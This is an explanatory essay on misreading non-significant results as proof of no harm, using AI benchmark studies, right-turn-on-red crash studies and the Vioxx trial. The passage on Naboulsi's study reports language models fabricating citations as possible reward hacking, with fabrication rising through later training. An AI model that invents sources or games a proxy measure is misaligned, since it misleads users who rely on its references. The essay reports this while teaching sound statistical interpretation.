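# Why a confidence interval that covers zero does not show that a harm has been eliminated

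## What an interval that covers zero says and what it leaves open

Safety researchers often compare how much harm occurs under two conditions, such as with a drug and with a placebo, before and after a change in traffic rules, or in an AI model with and without a safeguard. Chance alone makes the two counts differ a little, so researchers calculate a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, they call the difference "not statistically significant", and many then write that the harm is gone or never existed. This is an elimination claim, meaning a claim that a harmful effect is absent rather than smaller or undetected. The interval does not support that claim, because it also includes values other than zero, and some of them may be harms that nobody would accept.

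The usual form of the warning comes from two British medical statisticians, Altman and Bland (1995), whose paper *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had merely failed to find a significant difference. One of their examples was a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection that seals the vein, as treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. A calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled only 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they thought worthwhile was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their interval allowed cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart (a rise from 1% to 8% is 7 percentage points). Altman and Bland also cited 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only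 five gave a significant result, yet the pooled data showed 22% fewer deaths, and they blamed the many non-significant trials for the long delay before doctors appreciated the drugs.

Nine years later, Alderson (2004) reused the title *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* for an editorial in the same journal, the BMJ, and repeated that studies without a significant difference may have been too small to exclude an important one. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, replied that papers in the same issue as the editorial had ignored this advice. One concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against ear infections, but its confidence interval included an 18-percentage-point fall in the risk of another infection.

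The error is still common, even though the warning against it is famous. *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation of non-statistically significant results…* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) covers the abstracts of 50 randomised trials published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020, all with a non-significant main result. In 28 of them (56%, with an interval from about 42% to 69%), the trialists concluded that the treatments did not differ. Another 19 relied on the phrase "not significant", two favoured one of the treatments anyway, and one acknowledged uncertainty. Only four of the 50 gave any justification for a finding of no difference, such as an interval too narrow to contain an important effect. Hemming and colleagues also discuss ORBITA, one of the 50 trials, which compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a sham version in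 230 patients with chest pain. Patients who had the real procedure gained 16.6 seconds more exercise time, with an interval from −8.9 to 42.0 seconds. The trialists wrote that the procedure did no more than the placebo, although the interval easily included the 30-second gain they had set out to find.

### Six failures against one

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a small AI study, illustrates the statistics with simple numbers. It tested how language models respond when they receive a short description of how ready, focused and steady the user currently is. In one condition the model also received a response policy, a set of instructions about the form of its answer that the researchers had derived from that description. In the baseline condition it received neither. Human raters judged whether each answer fell below a safety floor. In one scenario, a user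 reports sudden weakness on one side of the body and trouble speaking, which are signs of a stroke, and an answer that advises waiting until tomorrow fails. The researchers worried that a model told that its user is exhausted might soften an urgent instruction.

With the policy, 6 of 72 cases failed. In the baseline, 1 of 72 did.

The *effect* is the true difference the policy makes to the failure rate, the difference we would measure with an unlimited number of such cases. Researchers observe only the *contrast*, the measured difference between the two conditions, which is 8.3% minus 1.4%, or +6.9 percentage points. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the effect is zero.

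A *p-value* measures how well the data fit that assumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test, including the null hypothesis, were correct. Here, that is the probability that seven failures shuffled at random among the 144 cases would split six to one or more unevenly, in either direction. This happens 11.6% of the time, so p = 0.116 (Fisher's exact test). By convention a result is significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this one is *non-significant*. With one failure in the baseline, the policy condition would have needed eight failures, rather than the six it had, for the result to be significant.

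One can run the same kind of test against other hypotheses: that the policy adds 5 points of failures, or 10, or 20. The effects that survive with p above 0.05 make up the 95% *confidence interval*, which for this contrast runs from −0.6 to +15.7 points. The 95% describes the method. Over very many valid studies, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect, and Greenland and colleagues stress that this gives no 95% probability for any single interval. (Zero only just falls inside the range, while p = 0.116 looks comfortable. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used a different formula for the interval, and Fisher's test is the stricter of the two when counts are small.)

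The data best fit the measured increase of 6.9 points in failures. They fit a policy that does no harm about as well as one that adds 15 points, since zero and 15 are both just inside the interval, at opposite ends. Greenland and colleagues list as an error the idea that a non-significant result means no effect was observed. Six failures against one is an observed difference, but it is unclear how much of it is due to chance.

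Whether a study of this size could have settled that question depends on its *power*, the probability that it gives a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Power rises with the number of cases and with the size of the effect. It is more convenient to calculate the *smallest detectable effect*, the true effect that the study would have a stated chance, usually 80%, of finding significant. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from the research organisation MDRC, explains why this effect is about 2.8 standard errors. If researchers repeated a study many times, their estimates would scatter around the true effect, and the standard error measures how widely. An estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, half of the estimates would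 be too small to be significant. For 80% of them to be significant, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or about 2.8 in total.

The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the matching formula for two groups: 2.8 × σ × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes and σ is the spread of individual outcomes. When each outcome is either a failure or not, σ depends only on the failure rate. Seven failures in 144 cases is a rate of 4.9%, which gives a σ of about 0.215. With 72 cases in each group, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points and the smallest detectable effect is about 10 points. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues neither prespecified nor reported a power calculation, so this figure is reconstructed from their counts. It is slightly too low because the formula ignores the strictness of Fisher's test.

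The study had at least a four-in-five chance of detecting harm only if the policy raised the failure rate by about ten percentage points, from 1.4% to more than 11%. That would be a large harm, roughly an eightfold increase in failures.

Studies usually have weak power to detect harms, partly because harms are usually rarer than benefits. Investigators also typically choose the size of their trials to detect the key benefits and not the risks, according to a set of slides on drug safety from the FDA, the US drug regulator.

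### Detected, bounded, absent

Writers use the same non-significant result to back three statements that differ a great deal in strength.

| Statement | What it takes | *PresenceBench* |
|---|---|---|
| No harm was detected | A p-value above 0.05 | True (p = 0.116) |
| Harm is below a stated size | An interval whose upper end is below that size | True for 16 points, unsupported for 10 or for 5 |
| Harm is absent | More than any interval can supply | Unsupported |

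"No harm was detected" is the weakest of these, and it is easier to reach with a smaller study. If Arroyo Gallego and colleagues had rated four times as many cases and found the same failure rates, 24 of 288 against 4 of 288, the standard error would have halved and the interval would have run from about +3.5 to +10.4 points, a clear finding of harm. If they had rated only a handful of cases, a non-significant result would have been almost certain whatever the policy did, so a developer who wants to report that no harm was detected can do so by testing very little.

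By contrast, a researcher has to collect data to claim that harm is below a stated size. The upper end of the interval is a *residual bound*, the largest remaining harm that the data have not ruled out at the stated confidence level. For the policy in *PresenceBench* it is 15.7 points, so the data are compatible with about one failure in six, compared with one in 72 for the baseline. Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much harm would matter in the application, which is a judgement. A bound of 15.7 points would be too high for a medical chatbot, for example. Researchers who want to conclude that a difference is negligible decide in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, then use an equivalence test.

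No study that counts failures in a sample can show that harm is absent. Every finite sample gives an interval with some width, so the data cannot distinguish an effect of exactly zero from nearby effects inside the interval. Greenland and colleagues note that even a p-value of 1, the maximum, leaves many other hypotheses highly consistent with the data, so it does not support a definitive conclusion of no association.

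Arroyo Gallego and colleagues described the excess of failures as sparse and hypothesis-generating, and did not claim that the policy worsens or improves safety. Where they could not show that models responded better to a correct description of the user than to a wrong one, they called the result a failure to detect. Hemming and colleagues found similar care in RIGHT-2, a trial in which 1,149 patients received either a drug that widens blood vessels or a dummy treatment very soon after a suspected stroke. The odds of a poor outcome were 1.25 times as high with the drug, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.60. The result was not significant because the interval includes 1, the ratio that means no difference. The trialists wrote that the range went from a clinically insignificant benefit to a clinically significant hazard, and they asked for more trials. A reader who saw only "not significant"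 would have missed that nearly the whole interval lay on the side of harm.

Greenland and colleagues also count it as an error to say that the data have refuted every effect outside the interval, because the interval rests on assumptions as well as data. The formula behind the residual bound of 15.7 points assumes that the 144 cases are independent. But Arroyo Gallego and colleagues drew all 360 of their safety cases, across five conditions, from 30 scenarios and four models, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced 8 of the 13 failures. Cases that share a scenario or a model tend to fail together. If they do so here, the interval should be wider and the bound higher.

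### What correction for multiple tests does to a harm

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues reported two p-values for the same contrast, 0.116 and an adjusted value of 0.579. The policy and its six failures are the same in both cases, even though the larger value makes the policy look much safer at a glance.

The adjustment reduces the risk of false positives from running several tests. A researcher who runs five independent tests at the 0.05 level, with no true effects, has about a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result. Holm's method, used here, limits that chance to at most 5% across the whole family of tests. It ranks the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The factor in *PresenceBench* was five, which is what the smallest p-value in a family of five would receive.

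To be significant after a fivefold correction, a result needs a raw p-value of 0.01 or less. With one failure in the baseline, the policy condition would then have needed ten failures instead of eight, and the smallest detectable effect grows from about 10 points to about 12. The correction makes harm harder to detect but no less likely, since the counts are the same and the best estimate is still +6.9 points. The adjusted p-value also depends on what else the researchers chose to test. If this had been the smallest p-value in a family of nine, the adjusted value would have been 1, the maximum, with the same seven failures in the same 144 cases.

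This strictness suits a claim of discovery, which might be one of several false alarms. For a safety claim, missing a harm (a Type II error) is worse than raising a false alarm (a Type I error). In its guidance on the statistics of clinical trials, the FDA accepts adjustment for multiple tests in safety analyses but adds that the Type II error "is usually of more concern". For the same reason, it prefers confidence intervals to tests when investigators want to show that a drug has no unacceptable harms. The interval shows the imprecision that comes with rare events, which an adjusted p-value of 0.579 does not.

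### Intervals that bound nothing

The interval in *PresenceBench* at least has a usable upper end, which some non-significant results lack. Another AI study from 2026 contains extreme examples of both. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often language models invent references, and whether asking for sources makes them do it more. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at the thing it stands for.) Naboulsi used another AI model to judge tens of thousands of references. Partway through, its verdicts shifted towards "fabricated", so Naboulsi estimated the effects again within each period of the judging.

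In the middle period, the estimated odds ratio for asking for citations was 9.1, with a 95% interval from below one thousandth to above one billion. If a model invents a reference in one answer out of three, an odds ratio of one thousandth would reduce that to about one answer in 2,000, and an odds ratio of one billion would make an invented reference practically certain. The interval includes every plausible effect. It also covers 1, which means no effect, so the result is "non-significant", like the contrast in *PresenceBench*.

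An interval like this typically arises when nearly all the answers in some group are the same, which leaves too little variation for the regression model to estimate its coefficient. Naboulsi warns that the large p-value here means the model could not identify the effect, and that reading it as a vanishing effect would be exactly backwards. The rest of the data support this warning. In the early period, where the estimate is stable, the same contrast has an odds ratio of 8.59 with an interval from 7.15 to 10.31, which is a large effect. A reader who went by significance alone would conclude that this effect disappeared in the middle of the study.

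Naboulsi also reports an informative null result. Before collecting any data, he predicted that the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, would raise fabrication most steeply on questions whose real sources are obscure. Across 15 models, the odds ratio for this extra steepness was 0.93 per training stage, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. The study had 83% power, before correction for multiple tests, to find an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi concludes that any extra rise still allowed by the data is at most one or two percent in odds per stage. This is a useful limit on that one pattern, but fabrication in general rose sharply with training on every kind of question.

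The ratio intervals 0.86 to 1.01 and 0.001 to 1 billion are both non-significant because they include 1, the value for no effect. The narrower one rules out large effects, but neither shows that the effect is zero.

### How much a null result counts for

Looking for harm and not finding it is still some evidence against harm, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

If there is no effect, 95% of studies come out non-significant, because researchers set the threshold that way. If there is an effect of a given size, the share that come out non-significant is 100% minus the power. The ratio of the two shares measures how strongly non-significance alone favours "no effect" over "an effect of that size". At 80% power the ratio is 95 to 20, or 4.75 to 1, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the effect a probability of about 17%. That is real evidence against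 the effect, but it does not rule the effect out. At 20% power the ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, and the probability falls only from 50% to 46%. The octreotide trial had 5% power, which makes the ratio 95 to 95, so its non-significant result was no evidence for or against the difference that its investigators cared about.

This arithmetic uses only the label "not significant", and a reader who has the numbers should use them. In *PresenceBench* the label alone favours no harm over a 10-point harm by about 4.75 to 1, since the study had roughly 80% power for an effect of that size. But the actual counts, six failures against one, are about five times as probable under a 10-point harm as under no harm, when each hypothesis is given the baseline failure rate that best fits the counts. Greenland and colleagues warn that a test can have 90% power against an alternative, give a non-significant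 result, and still leave the data more compatible with the alternative than with the null. It would be strange to call these counts evidence of safety, but they don't prove that the policy is harmful either. Seven failures are very few, and hypotheses close to the measured value always do well in such comparisons.

The objection is weakest when the comparison is between zero and a small harm, which is the comparison an elimination claim most depends on. If the true effect in *PresenceBench* were 2.5 points, a quarter of what the study could reliably detect, the study would have about 11% power to detect it. A non-significant result therefore favours no harm over this harm by only about 1.06 to 1. Yet adding 2.5 points to the baseline of 1.4% would nearly triple the failure rate. A larger study can separate zero from 2.5 points, but it would have the same difficulty with a harm of half a point,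 and a still larger study would have it with a tenth of a point.

Altman and Bland pointed out in 1995 that the harms at issue in public health are often small. Their examples were pesticide residues in drinking water, electromagnetic fields and leukaemia, and the possible spread of mad cow disease to people. Officials often said there was no evidence of a link in these cases, and Altman and Bland asked whether anyone could be comfortable that this meant no risk, or only a negligible one. They argued that how hard we look for a harm should depend on how serious it might be and how many people are exposed to it.

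## Right turns on red: small studies that each found no significant harm

In the 1970s, a rule that lets drivers turn right at a red light, after stopping and when the way is clear, spread to nearly all of the United States. California had allowed the turn since 1937. Most eastern states permitted it only where a sign said so, and they put up few signs. Virginia adopted this version in 1972, and three years later drivers could turn right on red at 8.6% of the approaches to the state's traffic lights. The 1973 oil crisis had made politicians keen to save the fuel that cars burn while they wait, and in February 1975 the Virginia legislature asked for a study of whether to keep, repeal or change the rule.

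In *Right Turn on Red*, Parker, Jordan and colleagues (1976), on the staff of the state's highway research council, recommended allowing the turn at every light unless a sign forbids it. They estimated that this would save three million gallons of fuel a year "without compromising highway safety". In a covering letter, the highway commissioner and the head of the highway safety division told the governor that they could "discern no significant hazard to motorists or pedestrians".

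By July 1975, 27 states already had the wider rule, so the study did not start the trend. That December, Congress passed an energy law that tied federal assistance to adopting such rules, and every state had one by January 1980, according to *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red* (Compton and Milton, 1994), a federal report to Congress. New York City kept its ban on right turns on red.

### Twenty intersections in Virginia

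Parker and colleagues counted crashes at 20 intersections for a year before the signs went up and a year after. Total crashes rose from 308 to 337, injury crashes from 43 to 60, and property-damage crashes from 265 to 277. The number of people injured rose from 69 to 72, and some later accounts mistake these figures for the property-damage crashes. None of the differences was significant. In a single sentence of their abstract, the researchers went from finding no significant increase in Virginia to claiming that "no increase would be expected" under the wider rule.

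The ratio of injury crashes is 60/43, or 1.395, and the two counts are enough to calculate an approximate 95% interval. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/43 + 1/60), or 0.20. Multiplying this by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 1.48, so the interval runs from 1.395 ÷ 1.48 to 1.395 × 1.48, or about 0.94 to 2.06. The counts are therefore consistent with anything from a 6% fall in injury crashes to a doubling. For all crashes, the ratio is 1.09, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.28.

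Some of the increase came from traffic, which grew by about 5%. Crashes per million trips rose only from 1.79 to 1.86. Adjusting for traffic also lowers the injury ratio to about 1.33, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.96, the upper end of which is still nearly a doubling. The study had an 80% chance of a significant result only if all crashes rose by about a quarter, or injury crashes by about 70%.

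The police reports give a reason to doubt that turning on red caused most of the extra injuries. Only two of the 60 later injury crashes may have involved such a turn. Ten other crashes definitely did and three more possibly did, but all 13 damaged only property. This makes the increase in injury crashes look more like chance. It also shows that the researchers chose an insensitive measure. More than 95% of the crashes in the second year had no known connection with the new rule, and ordinary variation among them could easily hide any harm from it.

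Parker and colleagues thought the 15 crashes reflected the turn replacing one kind of crash with another, since rear-end collisions had fallen from 83 to 79 while collisions at an angle had risen from 69 to 86. They admitted that these changes were not significant either, but wrote that a trend was visible. They also relied on a non-significant change in "conflicts", incidents in which a driver brakes or changes lanes to avoid a collision. An observer at another set of Virginia intersections recorded 171 conflicts before the change and 148 after it, and the abstract presents this as a real reduction in the potential for crashes. They therefore treated a non-significant 13.5% fall in conflicts as evidence of safety, despite having treated a non-significant 9% rise in crashes as no change.

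The 20 intersections were also unrepresentative of the state, because traffic engineers had picked them as relatively safe places for the turn, typically with few pedestrians and few cars turning right. Parker and colleagues warned readers to generalise only to similar intersections, but recommended a rule they expected to cover about 80% of approaches. They wrote that there were few statistics, if any, on the danger to pedestrians, but the letter to the governor reassured him about pedestrian safety.

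They took some comfort from seven earlier studies. Only one met both of their standards, for design and for choice of sites, but they argued that the studies were worth more as a group because nearly all had reached similar conclusions. The results varied more than the conclusions did. In two Indiana studies injury crashes rose while total crashes fell, in Oklahoma the crash rate fell by 4.7%, and at four intersections in Fort Lauderdale crashes rose by 21%. Studies can be worth more as a group, but only if someone combines their crash counts rather than their conclusions.

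### Adding up the counts

Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher at the University of Toronto, has criticised this way of reading studies for decades. His *Reflections on methods of statistical inference in research* (1982) argued that conclusive road safety experiments are hard to conduct, so knowledge accumulates gradually from small, noisy and diverse ones, and researchers need statistical tools suited to this. In *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004), he objected to testing each study separately, as if nobody had known anything beforehand, and compared it to "trying to sink a battleship by firing lead shot at it".

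Hauer lists four other studies of right turns on red alongside the one from Virginia. For each, he gives the number of crashes expected if the turn were not allowed and the number counted when it was. The table adds the ratios and approximate confidence intervals, and its last column combines each study with all those above it.

| Study | Expected | Counted | Ratio (95% interval) | Combined so far |
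|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 308 | 337 | 1.09 (0.94 to 1.28) | 1.09 (0.94 to 1.28) |
| Second | 19 | 24 | 1.26 (0.69 to 2.31) | 1.10 (0.95 to 1.28) |
| Third | 287 | 313 | 1.09 (0.93 to 1.28) | 1.10 (0.98 to 1.22) |
| Fourth | 74 | 92 | 1.24 (0.92 to 1.69) | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.23) |
| Fifth | 81 | 87 | 1.07 (0.79 to 1.45) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.22) |

Crashes rose in all five studies, but none of the increases was significant on its own, so someone who tests the studies one at a time may feel surer of safety after each. If the turn made no difference, and increases and decreases were equally likely, all five studies would show an increase about once in 32 times. In the last column, the estimate stays close to 1.1 while the interval around it narrows, and from the fourth study onwards the whole interval is above 1, though only just.

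This is an illustration, not a proper meta-analysis. It treats the expected numbers as simple counts, although they may have uncertainties of their own. Hauer also listed only some of the studies, and total crashes fell in others, such as those from Indiana and Oklahoma. If we raise Virginia's expected number to match the 5% growth in its traffic, the combined ratio drops from 1.11 to 1.09, the interval becomes 0.99 to 1.20, and the result is non-significant again. This adjustment would reverse the conclusion of a reader who goes by the label, but one who goes by the estimate would still think that crashes had probably risen by about a tenth, and would want better data.

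### Counting the right crashes

More small studies followed in the 1970s, and most were interpreted the same way as Virginia's. *Statistical power and underpowered statistics*, in the online guide Statistics Done Wrong, quotes one report that found "no reason to suspect" an increase in right-turn crashes with pedestrians.

Better data came from Preusser, Leaf and colleagues (1981), in *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents*, a study for the federal road safety agency. They processed 123,530 records of crashes with pedestrians and 64,296 of crashes with cyclists, from New York State, Ohio, Wisconsin, New Orleans and, for comparison, Los Angeles, which had allowed the turn for decades. They picked out the crashes in which a vehicle turning right at a traffic light hit someone, and fitted a time-series model to the monthly counts for each place to see whether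 they jumped when the law changed.

Crashes at traffic lights between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists rose everywhere the law had changed. Estimates of the increase ranged from 43% to 107% for pedestrians and from 72% to 123% for cyclists. The law took effect on three different dates between July 1975 and January 1977, and the increase in each place began when its law changed, so a nationwide change in traffic is an unlikely explanation. Crashes at traffic lights that involved other manoeuvres did not rise comparably. Preusser and colleagues also read more than 1,000 police reports of crashes during a turn on red. The reports suggested that drivers waiting to turn look left for a gap in the traffic, then pull forward into someone coming from the right. In these crashes, 67% of the pedestrians and 75% of the cyclists came from the driver's right. Many of the pedestrians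 had seen the car stopped at the light and assumed it would stay there.

The increase was easier to detect because the study was large and because it counted right-turn crashes separately. In the three states, crashes involving right turns at traffic lights rose from 1.47% to 2.28% of all pedestrian crashes. That increase adds less than 1% to total pedestrian crashes, so a study of the total alone would almost certainly have missed it.

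Zador and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar result in *Adoption of right turn on red* (1982). They compared six states that adopted the rule between 1974 and 1977 with three whose law stayed the same. Right-turn crashes at traffic lights rose by 21% more in the adopting states, and those involving a pedestrian rose by 57% more. The researchers concluded that states had adopted the rule too indiscriminately to meet Congress's condition that it be consistent with safety. Joksch (1982) analyzed the same data in finer detail in *Right-Turn-on-Red and Accidents* and put the overall increase at 14%. By the time Zador (1984) put it at 18% in a further analysis, *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, researchers were arguing about how large the increase was.

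Each estimate was rough on its own. *Permit right-turn-on-red*, an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse, a federal database of the effects of road safety measures, lists one of the pedestrian results from Preusser and colleagues as a ratio of 1.81, with a standard error of 0.4 before adjustment and 0.88 after. With the adjusted error, the confidence interval would include 1, so a strict reader could call even this near-doubling non-significant. The case for harm rests on similar results from several places and two research teams, and on a plausible mechanism.

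### How many people the rule harms

A rare kind of crash may still be rare after it doubles. Compton and Milton found in police data from Illinois, Indiana, Maryland and Missouri for the years around 1990 that turns on red were involved in 0.05% of all crashes. About 22% of these turn-on-red crashes involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and 93% of that group caused an injury. For deaths they could give only an upper limit. From 1982 to 1992, about 84 fatal crashes a year involved a vehicle turning right at an intersection that allowed the turn on red, but the national records did not show whether the light was red at the time. They thought the true number might be closer to zero than to 84 and judged the effect on road safety to be small.

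This is better reassurance than the commissioner's because it puts a number on the possible harm, and a legislator can weigh 84 fatal crashes a year against the fuel and time saved. But it does not measure how many crashes the rule adds. By the 1990s nearly every intersection allowed the turn, so researchers had no comparable ones without it, and Compton and Milton warned that estimates from the 1970s no longer applied. Statistics Done Wrong says that the misreading of small studies led to deaths. It probably led to some, but nobody has a count, and the states had other reasons for adopting the rule.

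The word "significant" has also caused trouble here. Compton and Milton describe a 1976 study for the Federal Highway Administration, which concluded that turns on red were associated with a "small and insignificant number of crashes". The same study estimated that up to 11,200 such crashes a year could occur if most intersections allowed the turn. Someone might accept 11,200 mostly minor crashes in return for the fuel saved, but that is a value judgement that can't be settled with a statistical test.

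Some researchers now think the harm from right turns on red outweighs the benefits. In *Right Turn on Red*, a review from the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, Appleyard, Pande and colleagues (2024) counted more than 39,000 right-turn collisions at the state's traffic lights between 2011 and 2022, with 217 deaths. Over half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. These figures cover all right turns at lights, so they overstate the harm from turning on red. Appleyard and colleagues accept that crashes from turning on red are a small share of the total, but they found that allowing the turn does little to cut emissions, and they expect electric cars to reduce that small benefit further. They recommend a general ban on the turn, with cities free to allow it where they choose.

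### Slow zones in New York

Hauer's second example concerns a measure meant to reduce harm. Between 2011 and 2016, New York City created 28 Neighborhood Slow Zones, 20-mph areas where about 540,000 people live. Two analyses of the same zones reached opposite conclusions. One estimated a 6% reduction in casualties, with an interval from an 11% increase to a 23% reduction, and concluded that the zones were not associated with significant reductions. The other estimated a 9% reduction, with an interval from 1% to 17%, and concluded that the zones were effective and good value for money.

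The two estimates differ by three points and the first interval contains all of the second, so the results agree despite their different conclusions. We cannot pool them as we did the right-turn studies, because they use the same data.

The first analysis suggested that New York had missed the benefits seen elsewhere because it had installed fewer traffic-calming devices than London, where slow zones had cut casualties by 24% to 42%. New York's zones probably did achieve less than London's, since the upper end of the New York interval is a 23% reduction, just below the lowest London figure. But the best estimate for New York was still a 6% reduction, and officials who read only the verdict might have abandoned the zones.

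### What can be said for the tests

Hauer would replace separate tests with methods that start from earlier findings and update them as new counts come in. Some people accept his examples but not this remedy. When the statistician Andrew Gelman posted *The harm done by tests of significance* on his blog, one reader replied that every case in it was a "fallacy of acceptance", meaning that researchers had accepted the null hypothesis merely because the data failed to reject it. On this view, the fault lies with the people who misread the test.

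The psychologist Richard Harshman, who shared a conference session with Hauer in January 2004, agreed that the error was widespread but wanted to keep significance tests. His paper *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways* (2004) pointed out that officials sometimes have to answer yes or no, for example on whether to outlaw right turns on red. An agreed threshold also makes it harder for researchers to see a trend only where they welcome it, as Parker and colleagues did with their conflicts and rear-end collisions. Small counts also mislead people, because one extra crash at an intersection with five crashes a year is a 20% increase.

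Harshman required a claim of no difference to pass a test as well. For crashes, this would be a one-sided equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that crashes increased by too much to call trivial. The Virginia counts would have passed only if the state had called a 25% increase in crashes trivial, or an 18% increase after adjusting for traffic. For injury crashes, the threshold without that adjustment would have been 94%.

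Such tests need larger samples, as Harshman conceded. Suppose that Virginia had set the limit at 10% and that the turn really made no difference. To have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below the limit, Parker and colleagues would have needed about 1,360 crashes in each period, roughly four times as many as they had. They would have had to watch nearly 90 intersections like theirs for a year before and a year after the change, or the same 20 for more than four years in each period.

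## Rofecoxib: the claim that heart risk was absent in the first 18 months

A large trial can run into the same problem as a small one when researchers split it into parts, because each part has fewer events than the whole. One such split became central to the American company Merck's defence against more than 11,500 lawsuits over rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller it sold as Vioxx. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block COX-2, an enzyme that drives inflammation, but they also block a related enzyme that protects the stomach, so they can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2 and does less of this damage. In an early trial, however, patients on a high dose of rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. Rofecoxib might have caused the extra heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented some in its group, or the difference might have been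 due to chance.

Better evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck funded to test whether rofecoxib stops bowel polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from returning. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report its findings on the heart in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The trial randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo, for a planned three years. Outside committees, who did not know which treatment a patient was taking, decided whether each suspected heart attack, stroke or other blood clot was genuine.

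They confirmed such events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). The relative risk, the rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial ended about two months early, on 30 September 2004, on the advice of its safety board, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

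Bresalier and colleagues also split the results at 18 months.

| Period | Events per 100 patient-years, rofecoxib | Events per 100 patient-years, placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 1.33 (22 events) | 1.13 (20 events) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 1.71 (24 events) | 0.38 (6 events) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

According to the abstract, the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months of treatment" and event rates were similar before then. Merck went further in court, arguing that the risk did not begin until 18 months and that short-term use was safe (Prakash, 2006, *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*).

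### What the first 18 months could show

The relative risk for the first 18 months is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial. Patients on rofecoxib had 0.20 extra events per 100 patient-years in this period, with an interval from 0.55 fewer to 0.94 more. If a million similar people took the drug for a year, the best estimate would be 2,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots, and the upper limit of the interval would be 9,400.

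The early period had only 42 events, so rofecoxib would have had to multiply the risk by about 2.4 to give an 80% chance of a significant result. If it had multiplied the risk by 1.92 from the first day, the chance would have been about 56%. The early counts favour no effect over a ratio of 1.92 by about three to one, which is weak evidence. It probably looks stronger than it is, because the researchers picked 18 months after seeing where the two groups' curves separated.

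Other harms appeared sooner. Heart failure and related conditions affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and four on placebo, and the groups began to differ at about five months. The outside committees did not check these cases, however. Blood pressure had risen within four weeks.

### Testing for a change in risk

The claim that the risk rose after 18 months is a comparison of the drug's early and later effects. An *interaction test* makes this comparison directly. Its null hypothesis is that the drug has the same effect in both periods, whatever that effect is. The test assesses whether the gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would usually produce.

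The simplest calculation, using only the table above, puts the later relative risk at 3.8 times the earlier one, with an interval from about 1.2 to 12 and a p-value of about 0.03. This calculation assumes that somebody fixed the 18-month boundary before seeing the data, so the result supports Merck less than it appears to. If the relative risk never changed and researchers could put the boundary wherever the change looked largest, except near the start or end of the trial, they would get a p-value this small about a quarter of the time.

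The rates in the table are another reason for doubt. The event rate on rofecoxib rose by 29% from the first period to the second, while the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds. On a logarithmic scale, the fall on placebo accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in relative risk. Taking a placebo for 18 months would not protect people from heart problems, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. Sicker patients leaving the trial early may also have contributed.

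The analysis plan included a test that doesn't need a cutoff such as 18 months. It used a Cox model, which compares the two groups' *hazards*. A hazard is the rate of events at a given moment among patients who have not yet had one. The basic model assumes that the ratio of the hazards stays constant. To check this, researchers add a term that lets the ratio change with the logarithm of time, and test whether that change is zero. Bresalier and colleagues reported p = 0.01 and wrote that this confirmed a changing effect.

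### The correction

On 30 May 2006, Merck announced that it had wrongly described one of its statistical methods. The paper said the researchers had used the logarithm of time but, as The Pharma Letter explained, the p-value of 0.01 came from a model that used time itself. With the logarithm, the p-value was 0.07.

When the model uses time itself, it tests for a steady change in the difference between the groups from month to month. The version with the logarithm of time tests for an equal change each time the duration doubles, so the step from month 1 to month 2 counts as much as the step from month 18 to month 36. A difference that appears late tends to stand out more when the model uses time itself. Either choice is defensible, but a plan prevents researchers from picking the more striking result only if they follow it.

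The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, posted a correction on 26 June. A blog post, *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006), reproduces the main changes. The journal deleted the 18-month claim and a sentence on the "earlier separation" in heart failure from the abstract, and a similar claim from the discussion. In the results, it added that the curves seemed to separate at 18 months but that the test for a change over time was not significant.

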